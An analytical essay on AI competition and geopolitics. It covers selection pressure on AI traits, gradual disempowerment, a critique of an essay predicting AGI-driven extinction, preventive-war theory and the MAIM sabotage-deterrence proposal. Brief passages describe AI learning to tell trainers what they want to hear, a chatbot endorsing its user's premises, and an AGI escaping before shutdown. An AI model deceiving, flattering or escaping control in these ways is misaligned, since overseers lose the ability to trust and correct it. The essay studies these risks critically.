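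How well this answer works depends on whether the traits businesses pay for are dangerous. Businesses will pay for AI that finishes a job without supervision, so competition favors autonomy. They won't knowingly pay for AI that deceives them, but they can reject only the deception they notice. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI that hides its selfish motives must already have some, so selection hasn't explained where those motives came from. Their reply is good on the will to survive but weaker on deception. As Hendrycks notes, people who train an AI reward what they believe to be true, so they can teach it to tell them what they want to hear. The AI doesn't need a motive of its own to do that.

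The comparison with dogs is a much weaker answer to Kulveit and colleagues, because their argument applies even if every AI is perfectly obedient. A machine doesn't have to be selfish to replace workers, just as tractors replaced horses on farms. An obedient machine can do the work of a tax inspector or a soldier, and the government then needs one fewer person.

### Changing what competition rewards

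Competition favors whatever brings in money or power, and people can change what that is. Shareholders can insist that a human manager approve large decisions. Voters can elect governments that tax automated firms or make their owners pay for any harm they cause. Boudry and Friederich cite air travel as a precedent. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety, regulators enforce standards and courts award damages. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements helped to bankrupt the airline.

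Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI will be harder to regulate than reactors or aircraft. Engineers know the main ways those can fail, but AI has many more uses and they understand its inner workings much less well. Gradual disempowerment also lacks the identifiable victims and date of a plane crash. A ministry could slowly stop listening to people without ever doing anything a court could punish.

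Regulators would not have to stop AI-run firms altogether. In the growth example, if a tax or a rule cut those firms' growth from 10% to 5%, they would take about 240 years to reach half of all output, instead of 70. If it cut their growth to 3%, their share of output would never rise.

But a country with such a rule would grow more slowly than one without. If two economies start equal and one grows by 10% a year while the other grows by 3%, the first is 3.7 times as large after 20 years. In one of Critch's versions, countries with loose rules attract the automated companies and boom, and stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Lasting rules might therefore need an international agreement, which would face the same problems of trust and inspection as an agreement to slow AI development.

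The companies would also resist. Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its wealth to influence governments and public opinion. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies would have its own reasons to avoid restricting them. Voters therefore have the most power to set the rules now, while the economy still depends on their work.

### Is extinction inevitable?

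In the most extreme version of the argument, such rules could not work. *Capitalism as the Catalyst for AGI-Induced Human Extinction*, a 2025 essay by A. Nobody, argues that competition will destroy humanity whatever anyone intends. Reckless companies would beat careful ones, and governments would secretly break any worldwide ban. People would come to rely on AGI for infrastructure, decisions and government, while it rewrote itself to be more efficient. It would eventually reorganize the world in a way that had no place for them. Parts of the essay also make a different argument, in which the AGI escapes and moves against people before they can switch it off.

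The essay became the first chapter of a book. That chapter, *The Competitive Engines of AGI-Induced Extinction*, calls the loss of control "near-inevitable". Other writers think competition makes it harder to build AI that reliably does what people want. The writer A. Nobody thinks competition makes building such AI impossible, and wrote in a comment on the essay that humanity can survive AGI only if every form of competitive pressure ends.

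Some of the premises are too strong. Companies sometimes hold back, as OpenAI did when it paused its largest training run in August 2026. A. Nobody replies that one reckless developer is enough. This reply has some force, because if each of 20 developers had an independent 5% chance of abandoning all caution, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would do so. But that developer would also have to keep up with the other 19, some of which would have far more computing power.

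The essay also quotes ChatGPT, which helped write it, describing the essay's logic as "highly robust". As one commenter pointed out, a chatbot tends to build on whatever premises its user supplies, so its agreement is weak evidence.

Another reader objected that A. Nobody had shown only that extinction could happen, not that it will. Even if each step is likely, the whole chain may be unlikely. Five steps with an 80% chance each have only a 33% chance of all happening. The reader thought it would be more accurate to describe a small risk every year that would eventually lead to extinction. A. Nobody replied that, given enough time, what could happen will happen, just as a skyscraper built on sand will fall even if no one can predict when.

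Whether that is true depends on how the yearly risk changes. If it stays at 1%, the chance of catastrophe within a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, and it approaches certainty after that. If the risk instead starts at 1% and shrinks by 5% a year, to 0.95% in the second year and about 0.90% in the third, the yearly risks never add up to more than 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. The chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is then about *e*^−0.2, or 82%, so the total risk never gets much above 18%.

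Catastrophe is certain in the long run only if the yearly risks add up to infinity. Even then, it can take too long to matter. Suppose the risk is 1% in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on. Catastrophe is then certain eventually, but the chance of it happening within a century is only 5%, and that chance would take about 10^43 years to reach 63%.

A. Nobody could reply that competition will make the risk grow. If the annual risk started at 1% and rose by 5% a year, the chance of catastrophe within 50 years would be almost 90%. The risk might also fall for a while and then level off. At a constant 0.1% a year, the chance of catastrophe would reach 63% in about a thousand years. So on any timescale that matters, a catastrophe that could happen will happen only if people fail to keep reducing the risk, and A. Nobody's reply assumes they will fail.

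A fixed yearly risk is in any case an awkward way to describe a gradual loss of control, because a gradual loss gives people warning. They can watch AI-run firms take a larger share of output and can change the rules along the way. If those firms grew 10% a year, they would take 35 years to produce even a tenth of all output, or six years if they grew 50% a year.

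## Would a state attack a rival's AI project?

A government that expects a rival's AI to leave it helpless can bomb data centers, sabotage models or kill researchers instead of racing to build its own. Such an attack would usually be preventive, driven by fear of what the rival might become. But many governments have feared a rival's growth without going to war over it, so fear alone can't explain why a state would attack.

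### Why states fight at all

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that know how a war would probably end should both prefer to agree on something like that outcome without fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) illustrates this with two states dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each state $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each state (0.5 × $100 − $20), so both do better with any split that leaves each more than $30.

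More generally, let *p* be one state's chance of winning, and let *a* and *b* be the damage war would do to it and its rival, as shares of the prize. The first state prefers any share above *p* − *a* to war, and the rival prefers peace as long as the first state's share is below *p* + *b*. The range of deals that both prefer to war is therefore *a* + *b* wide, which equals the total damage from war. So to explain an attack, one has to show both that the state expected to gain from it and why its rival didn't offer it as much to stay at peace.

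Fearon finds two good explanations. One is that states know things about their own strength that they can't credibly reveal. If both states in the example feel sure of victory, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 satisfies both. They could share what they know, but each has reason to exaggerate, and revealing a war plan may ruin it. AI could make this worse. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems.

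The other explanation is a commitment problem. A deal exists that both states prefer to war, but one of them would later have reason to break it. Fearon thinks this problem causes preventive war.

### The promise a rising state can't make

A rising state would rather make concessions than be attacked while it is still weak. It can concede a great deal now, but it can't guarantee that it will be as generous once it is strong, and the declining state knows this. In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be invaded.

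A two-period version shows when this happens. The prize is worth 1 in each period, and the declining state gives the second period *d* times as much weight as the first. If it attacks in the first period, it wins the prize for both periods with probability *p*. It also loses *c* per period because of the war, so attacking is worth (*p* − *c*)(1 + *d*).

If it waits, the most it can get now is the whole prize, worth 1. Later, its stronger rival will concede only what the declining state could still get by fighting. Let *q* be its chance of winning by then. The state attacks now if

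(*p* − *c*)(1 + *d*) > 1 + *d*(*q* − *c*),

where the last term counts as zero once *q* is below *c*, because a war would no longer be worth fighting. The table gives four examples with *d* = 2.

| Chance of winning now | Chance later | Cost of war | Value of attacking | Most it can get by waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Near 0 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1 | Attack |
| 0.5 | Near 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | Wait |
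| 0.4 | Near 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | Wait |

The declining state has the same poor prospects in the first three rows but attacks in only one of them. It holds back if attacking would do it more harm or would be slightly less likely to succeed.

Even in the first row, both states would do better by splitting the prize equally in both periods than by fighting. Each would get 1.5, compared with the 1.2 it expects from war. The rising state would willingly agree to this split now, but later it could take everything. In the second row, the declining state waits only if its rival gives it at least 0.6 of the prize today.

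*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) found the same mechanism in several kinds of conflict. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts in a single step by more than the two states would save by not fighting. Suppose war destroys a fraction *f* of everything at stake, and both states care about the future almost as much as the present. Powell lets the declining state make the offers, so it gets somewhat more by waiting than it does in the table. It attacks if its chance of winning is about to drop by more than *f*/(1 − *f*). For a war that destroys 20%, the drop has to exceed 25 percentage points. For a war that destroys half, it would have to exceed 100 points, so no shift in power could make the war worthwhile.

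The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. If a war would destroy 20% of what is at stake, a sudden drop of 40 points would start it, but the same drop in ten equal steps would not. An intelligence explosion is therefore more dangerous than gradual progress, even if both lead to the same balance of power.

Powell also describes how a state may go to war even when power isn't shifting, because deterring its rival forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. An AI race that kept absorbing a large part of both economies could create the same motive.

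A rising state can sometimes avoid war by limiting its own strength. Fearon compares this to the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory let others gain some too. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers something similar for the United States, which might persuade its adversaries that it would not use AI to trample them. It would only have to remove enough doubt to keep an adversary from choosing war. But a later president could break a promise about how the country will use its AI, which is the problem Fearon describes. Measures that limit what the United States can do would be more convincing, but it would be much harder to win domestic support for them.

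### What leaders would have to believe

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, apply this kind of reasoning to AGI. The newsletter Import AI quotes their four variables:

- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect;
- how well the different forms of preventive action would work;
- what those actions would cost;
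- how inevitable leaders think a conflict with the rival is.

The first three correspond roughly to the fall from *p* to *q*, the size of *p*, and *c*. The fourth matters because a state has less to fear from a stronger neighbor if it expects them to get along.

An attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. Burdette and Demelash still judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. A retitled version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions.

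The two-period formula suggests one reason why a monopolist might be more dangerous. Suppose the leader's chance of winning a war will fall from 0.9 to 0.5 once its rival catches up, while the laggard's will fall from 0.4 to zero if the leader gets further ahead. Both chances fall by 0.4, but with *c* = 0.1 and *d* = 2, the leader expects 2.4 from attacking and at most 1.8 from waiting, so it attacks. The laggard expects 0.9 from attacking and might get 1 by waiting. The leader is harder to satisfy with concessions because it expects so much from a war, and its rival can't offer it more than the whole prize today.

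"Low" is probably about as precise as an estimate of the likelihood of an attack can be. *War Is in the Error Term*, a 1999 reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. On this view, whether a particular crisis ends in war is a matter of chance.

If beliefs drive the danger, warning governments about powerful AI could increase it. Import AI calls this a trap for people who work on AI policy, because keeping leaders uninformed also seems wrong. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) offers a little evidence that the beliefs matter. In the exercises it describes, on how the US government should respond to the development of AGI, participants who thought AGI would give the first country a lasting edge recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. But an aggressive response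 isn't necessarily an attack, and participants in an exercise don't face the consequences of what they recommend.

### Four views of the danger

The essays in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) differ on where the danger comes from. RAND and Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned them.

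Sarah Kreps worries most about a long period before AGI arrives in which governments can only guess at each other's progress. She thinks a faster and more open race might be safer because it would shorten that period. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because it makes companies and countries cut corners. He also warns that a state might feel compelled to strike if it believed a rival was close to neutralizing its nuclear deterrent.

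Openness would help if wars over AI began with miscalculation. It would do less to stop a preventive attack, which can happen even when both sides agree about how power is shifting. In Powell's account of the 1930s, Britain and France made concessions to Hitler while they were unsure what he wanted, and Britain became more willing to fight as it grew more certain. A government that could see exactly how close its rival was to AGI might likewise become more convinced that it had to act.

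Fearon himself contributed an essay, and he doesn't think AGI will shift power in the way his theory requires. A country with nuclear weapons can deter an invasion even if its economy is tiny, as North Korea does, so losing the race to AGI wouldn't leave China or the United States open to conquest. He also expects delays, because even if an AI designed a superb drone swarm, people would still have to build the factories and train the troops. His essay argues that if AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to get such power first would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with it.

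Karl Mueller answers that leaders act on their beliefs about AGI, whether or not those beliefs are true. He considers preventive attack the most likely path from an AI race to war. But a war also requires deterrence to fail, and he isn't sure that China would want to attack. Its leaders might prefer to let American companies do the pioneering work, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI owned by a private company.

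Fearon and Mueller can both be right. Fearon's reasoning is a good guide to what a well-informed government should do, while Mueller is concerned with governments that are badly informed or badly frightened. The United States set a clear precedent for this after the attacks of September 2001, when, according to a 2006 RAND study, its leaders promised to strike potential adversaries before they could attack. In 2003 it invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction, and inspectors later found no stockpiles.

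### How often states have struck first

Preemptive wars, which begin because a government thinks it is about to be attacked, are very rare. The political scientist Dan Reiter counted three among the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's war with its neighbors in 1967.

Fearon's model suggests why. Suppose that in the $100 example whichever side strikes first wins 80% of the time. A surprise attack is then worth $60, so each side needs at least $60 to keep the peace, but there is only $100 to divide. If the first striker wins 65% of the time, an attack is worth $45, and some splits give both sides enough to keep the peace. Advantages large enough to rule out every stable deal are probably uncommon. Leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the value of attacking first, yet they had long lived at peace with the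 same weapons. Fearon also finds it far-fetched that two states would go to war over a pure stag hunt, since they could talk to each other.

Preventive motives are more common. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who judged that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. This is consistent with Reiter's count, because a war can have both motives. In 1914, for example, German leaders feared both Russia's growing army and its mobilization.

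The closest precedent for a monopoly on AGI is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, which the United States did not go to war to keep. In the formula's terms, an attack had a doubtful chance of success and a high cost. The United States had only about 50 bombs in the middle of 1948, and the Soviet army could have responded by overrunning Western Europe. American intelligence also thought the Soviets would most likely have a bomb in mid-1953, so the government believed it had more time than it did. A 1950 policy review, NSC-68, rejected a surprise attack partly because many Americans would find it morally repugnant.

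The United States faced a similar choice over China. The Kennedy administration asked the Soviet Union about joint action against the Chinese nuclear program, without success. In September 1964, President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked American strike, and China tested its first bomb the next month. American officials didn't expect the bomb to shift the balance of power much, and they had no military option that seemed likely to end the program without unacceptable consequences.

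In a 2010 study, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps looked more systematically at attacks on nuclear programs, including attacks that governments seriously considered but did not carry out. States were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, when the two countries had fought before, when their foreign policies clashed, and when the country seeking the bomb was highly autocratic. Fuhrmann and Kreps concluded that states will accept serious consequences if they feel threatened enough.

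That is consistent with the table, even though a higher cost deters a frightened state there, because *c* measures the cost of war as a share of what is at stake. A government that thinks its survival is at stake will treat the same number of deaths as a smaller *c*, so fear encourages war partly by lowering *c*. This is troubling for AI, because people who expect superintelligence often say that everything is at stake.

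### Did the attacks work?

Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor in 1981 was a tactical success, but its effect on Iraq's nuclear program is still disputed. Iraq responded with a larger, secret effort to build a bomb. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that the attack made Iraq commit to a program that had been drifting. Defenders of the strike can answer that Iraq still had no bomb when the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended its program. Nobody knows how far Iraq would have gotten with the reactor intact. The result was clearer in Syria, where Israel destroyed a reactor in 2007 and the government neither retaliated openly nor rebuilt it.

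Sabotage has had a more limited effect. The Stuxnet worm, usually attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around the end of 2009, roughly a tenth of the total there. Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium.

In June 2025, Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites and killed several of its scientists, and the United States then attacked three of the sites with much heavier bombs. An early American intelligence assessment was that the attacks had set back Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Iran suspended its cooperation with international inspectors, which made its remaining uranium harder to track. In March 2026, Iran and the United States were fighting again.

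Most of these attacks delayed the programs without ending them, and Iraq and Iran responded by hiding work from inspectors. An attack on an AI project could have the same effect. The victim might move its computers to protected sites, give the project more money, and drop any safety measures or outside evaluations that were slowing it down.

### From reactors to data centers

A delay is worth more in an AI race than in a contest over nuclear weapons. A country that sets back a neighbor's nuclear program by a year faces the same problem a year later. But an attack that delayed American AI companies by a year could turn their average lead of seven months into a five-month lead for China, provided that China's own projects escaped retaliation. If both sides thought a short lead would be decisive, even a modest chance of causing such a delay would be tempting.

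An attack might not do lasting damage to a rival's AI project. Data centers are easy to find, and militaries already target them. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But a developer can store copies of a trained model elsewhere and spread its computing over many sites, and its researchers remember how they built the model. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) recommends making the American AI industry resilient enough to discourage an attack, an idea taken from the Cold War. Mueller acknowledges in an earlier essay, however, that the defender has to pay for protection in advance, while the attacker can look for whatever is still unprotected.

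The biggest difference is that the victim could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Iraq, Syria and Iran had none when their enemies bombed them, but the United States and China both have them. If a war between the United States and China destroyed half of what they were fighting over, Powell's condition would rule it out, however much power was about to shift. American analysts have nevertheless begun to discuss strikes on Chinese data centers as a policy option, and critics answer that such strikes could start a general war.

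These calculations are about open war, in which the loser loses everything, but a state whose covert cyberattack fails may be no worse off than before. Mueller points out that a state with little to lose by attacking has little reason not to try, even when success is very unlikely. The victim may not be able to prove who was responsible, which makes it harder to threaten retaliation. An attack on an AI project is therefore more likely to resemble the Stuxnet cyberattack than the bombing of the Osirak reactor. The main danger would be the response, especially if the victim blamed the wrong country or mistook the sabotage for the start of a larger attack. Some strategists think the threat of such sabotage could deter states from racing, a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

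## Could threats of sabotage keep the race stable?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes MAIM. Hendrycks, who also wrote the paper on natural selection among AIs, directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Their strategy also covers keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and staying competitive with rivals, but MAIM has drawn most of the criticism.

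### Why rivals would not wait

Suppose a government learns that a rival is close to building superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of it, the rival could develop new weapons faster than anyone else and perhaps neutralize other countries' nuclear arsenals. If the rival loses control, the AI threatens everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the government would act before the project was finished, because it would be in danger either way and couldn't rely on the rival's promise to behave well.

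A government could start by spying on its rival, then secretly degrade the rival's training runs, then launch open cyberattacks, then physically attack data centers or their power supply. It could go further and attack targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues call this an escalation ladder, and a government that starts at the bottom gives its rival a chance to back down.

AI projects are also currently easy to disrupt. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that advanced AI requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Most AI companies have lax security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile enough that a powerful state could block it for months or years. A developer that tried to fix all this would fall behind its competitors.

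Hendrycks and colleagues therefore think that MAIM already describes the situation between the great powers, even without a treaty. But threats that nobody has explained could cause panic, so they recommend several ways to make them safer:

- Governments tell each other which AI projects they would consider intolerable and how they would respond.
- Developers build data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
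- Countries avoid fortifying their AI projects in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance.
- Rivals check on each other, for instance through inspections of data centers and chips that reveal their location.

In time, inspections could replace much of the spying and sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that governments would accept inspections without strong pressure, which the threat of sabotage would supply. However, leaving projects unfortified is harder to reconcile with keeping AI away from terrorists, because security weak enough for a foreign intelligence agency to get through might let other thieves in too.

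### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other and survive. A country in that situation is safe if it waits. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* shows why a country in an AI race may not be. In its model, a nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than

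(*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π,

where *I* is the cost of the attack, *D* is the damage if it fails, and π is now the chance that it disarms the victim. If the cost is 10, the damage 100 and the chance 70%, the prize must be above 57. If the damage is 1,000, it must be above 443. In an AI race that is already under way, the threshold stays at about 14, as in the earlier example, because the loser suffers from a disaster either way and can't retaliate against a superintelligence.

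MAIM addresses this by having states act before superintelligence exists, which makes it a threat of preventive attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to the campaign against Iran's nuclear program. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War because it would keep both sides constantly ready to strike first.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, including an obvious trigger, an identifiable attacker, and forces that can survive an attack and hit back. They think these features are missing or doubtful in the case of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation or on identifying the attacker, because a developer that expects someone to ruin its project has reason to hold back even if it will never find out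 who did it. This answers those two points well, but a preventive attacker still needs to know when to act and how to succeed.

### What the threat needs

Deterrence works by attaching a cost to something a rival might otherwise do. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, lists seven conditions for it in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay that gives his own views. For sabotage to deter a bid for superintelligence, the most important requirements are:

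1. a clear line that the rival has to cross on the way to superintelligence;
2. the ability to see when the rival crosses it;
3. the ability and the will to stop the project, or to make it cost more than it is worth;
4. enough time to do so before the project succeeds;
5. the rival's confidence that nobody will attack it if it holds back.

Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at fully automated AI research, in which huge numbers of AI systems design the next generation without people. Abecassis thinks this leaves almost no margin for error. Progress towards automated research is also gradual, so a country could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. Even people on the same side may disagree about where they stand, as participants in the exercises by Predd and colleagues did when they defined AGI differently.

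Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague line can still deter. American generals have suggested that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without saying exactly what would count, and nobody has brought down the American power grid. But a country loses little by leaving a power grid alone. An AI company finds it much harder to stay away from automated research, because every model that is better at programming is also better at helping to build AI. The American policy is also a problem for MAIM because, as Wildeford and Delaney point out, China might fear a nuclear response if it used a cyberattack to cripple an American AI project.

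The disagreement about time is over how fast an intelligence explosion would be. Abecassis thinks it could be over in days or weeks, before a rival could react. Hendrycks and Khoja say that it would take months to years according to most projections, and that inspections could support drawing the line earlier if those projections prove too optimistic.

Abecassis would start with an earlier line, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers. Factories and data centers are easier to monitor than research, and a government would have more time to respond. But the world would give up, or at least delay, much of the good that advanced AI could do. The United States and China would also have to concede much more than they would under a ban on fully automated research.

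### False alarms and missed projects

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that rivals will struggle to tell when a line has been crossed, wherever it is drawn. He gives four reasons. Spies can count chips and data centers, but a better algorithm may matter more, as when the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with its R1 model in January 2025. A breakthrough might come faster than intelligence agencies can assess it. Development is spread over many companies and sites. And espionage can raise tensions, since an agent who can check on a rival's progress can usually steal the work too.

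A government can therefore raise a false alarm or miss a real advance. In Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistakes this for a bid for superintelligence, or it fails to notice a powerful new model design.

An invented example shows how these mistakes affect a threat. Suppose a rival has a 30% chance of being able to bid for superintelligence. If a bid succeeds, the rival gains 100 and the threatening state loses 100. The state attacks whenever its intelligence services report a bid. An attack always stops the bid, but the rival loses 50 and the state loses 40, mainly because the conflict may escalate. Without the threat, the rival would bid whenever it could, and the state would expect to lose 30.

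If the intelligence services miss 20% of bids, a rival that bids expects to lose 20 (0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 50 = −20). If they also raise a false alarm 10% of the time when there is no bid, a rival that holds back expects to lose 5 (0.1 × 50). The rival therefore holds back, and the state expects to lose only 4 (0.1 × 40), from its own mistaken attacks.

| Bids missed | False alarms | Rival's payoff from bidding | Rival's payoff from holding back | State's expected loss |
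|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | −20 | −5 | 4 |
| 20% | 50% | −20 | −25 | 29.6 |
| 50% | 10% | 25 | −5 | 23.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 25 | −25 | 35 |

With accurate intelligence, the threat of sabotage cuts the state's expected loss from 30 to 4. If false alarms rise to 50%, the threat is almost worthless. The rival bids even though most bids fail, because a country that holds back is likely to be attacked anyway. If the intelligence services also miss half of all bids, the state would do better to make no threat.

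Even the best case in the table has a drawback, because the rival never bids and so every attack the state carries out hits a harmless project. If the chance of a false alarm were 10% every year, the chance of at least one such attack within ten years would be 65%.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Arnold that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that a frightened government might attack on bad information even without a theory of deterrence. But a government that adopted MAIM would prepare attacks and announce what would trigger them, so it is fair to judge the policy by the number of mistaken attacks.

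They also expect inspections to improve visibility. Abecassis finds this circular because a state needs a credible threat to obtain inspections, but needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could threaten other targets instead, such as ordinary AI services, but the threatened country might see that as blackmail and refuse inspections.

The escalation ladder is a better answer to the problem of false alarms, because a government can begin with a mild response. Suppose the state in the example responds with a cyberattack that causes a loss of 5 for itself and 10 for the rival, and the attack still stops every bid the state detects. With 20% of bids missed and 10% false alarms, the rival would bid anyway, since it has little to lose. But the state's expected loss would be only about 7.6, so sabotage that worked this well would be useful even if it deterred nobody.

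### Can sabotage stop a project?

Abecassis doubts that sabotage would work nearly so well. If a training run is corrupted, the developer can go back to an earlier copy of the model. A cyberattack on hardware may destroy only a fraction of it before someone turns off the power. In war games he has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects. This slowed the projects but didn't stop them. He acknowledges that a handful of games is a limited sample.

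Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised a similar objection to physical attacks in a 2025 commentary for RAND. As Mazarr later summarized it, they argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Sabotage that only delays a project deters much less. If an attack stops only half the bids in the example, the rival gains by bidding even when the intelligence is accurate, and the state's expected loss is 30.4, slightly more than with no threat.

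Rehman and his co-authors also saw a problem with sabotage that works. A country loses its project whether it gives it up or an enemy destroys it, so it might as well try. In the example, if an attack did the rival no harm beyond making its bid fail, bidding would be worth 0.2 × 100 = 20 and holding back would be worth 0. To deter the rival, the state would have to threaten more than the AI project. Strategists call this deterrence by punishment, as opposed to deterrence by denial, which only makes the rival's attempt likely to fail. Abecassis notes that threats of punishment are generally more likely to escalate.

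Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if a rival goes ahead. The rival would have to divert money from research to protection. It might choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack, and if it ignored repeated warnings, everyone would know its intentions. This meets the objection that MAIM is pointless unless it stops a race, but a determined rival could still keep racing while under attack. Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe that a state expecting such attacks would pursue superintelligence whatever the consequences.

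The danger could also grow as defenses improve. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are fairly sympathetic to deterrence because it would slow both sides down. But they warn that if AI projects became resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. The proposal to leave projects unfortified is meant to prevent this, but it requires each country to keep its most valuable technology exposed to its main enemy.

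### Would states behave this way?

Hendrycks and colleagues both predicted and recommended MAIM, and Wildeford and Delaney criticized them for not separating the prediction from the recommendation. The prediction could be right even if the policy is bad. Delaney later divided the prediction into three claims in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, assuming that the United States leads and China is the likely saboteur. The percentages are his own estimates, and each assumes that the earlier claims are true.

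| Claim | Estimate | A reason to believe it | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% | An intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into dominance | Even superintelligence may struggle to disable every nuclear weapon |
| China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack | 60% | No American promise would be binding once the United States was dominant | China may fear retaliation, or expect to catch up by copying |
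| The United States will back down and not risk a world war | 60% | The American public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance | American leaders may think China is bluffing, or refuse to look weak |

Multiplying Delaney's estimates gives a 25% chance that threats or attacks of this kind keep the United States from building superintelligence alone. They also imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). This dangerous outcome is therefore two-thirds as likely as the one MAIM predicts. These are one analyst's guesses, but anyone who finds MAIM's prediction plausible has to estimate how likely the United States is to refuse to back down.

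Hendrycks and Khoja had already replied to doubts about whether governments would see the danger in time. They wrote that spies and military hackers routinely prepare to disrupt rivals' technology, and that Chinese analysts are probably as alert to the importance of AI as American ones. This makes it likely that both countries will be able to attack, but it is weaker evidence that their leaders would give the order. Delaney, who took their reply into account, thinks a decision to attack would be psychologically and institutionally hard, but less so if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

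Sabotage could also become common without stopping the race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), written for RAND, models the contest between the United States and China. The simplest version, a single round, is a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries sabotage each other. Repeated rounds, preemptive strikes and the possibility of sudden "wonder weapons" all make matters worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and AI with the wrong goals. The simplest version resembles the war games that Abecassis described, in which both sides attacked and neither gave up. For MAIM to hold, states must also be willing to stop racing.

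### Would it be a good policy?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr thought MAIM would be worse than useless, and called its threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. They expected each government to watch the other's AI projects "with an intensity verging on paranoia", ready to start a war over ambiguous evidence. A country that feared an attack would also have reason to build superintelligence faster, because it might let the country prevent the attack.

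Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the attempt to dominate everyone else is the coercive act, and that sabotage is self-defense. This is persuasive if a rival is plainly about to gain total power, but much less so if a government only suspects it, and each side could sincerely describe its own project as a precaution against the other's. They also argue that critics who call MAIM unstable are blaming it for dangers that superintelligence creates anyway. Clear threats and regular talks might be safer than unexplained threats. That is a reason to prefer MAIM to a race in which states attack without warning, but it doesn't show that MAIM is safer than every alternative.

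Delaney compares three outcomes: the threats lead to a joint slowdown, they lead to nuclear war, or China makes no threats and the United States races alone. Someone who thinks controlling superintelligence will require a long pause may accept some risk of war to get one, but someone who thinks control will be easier, or who dreads sharing the future with the Chinese government, may not.

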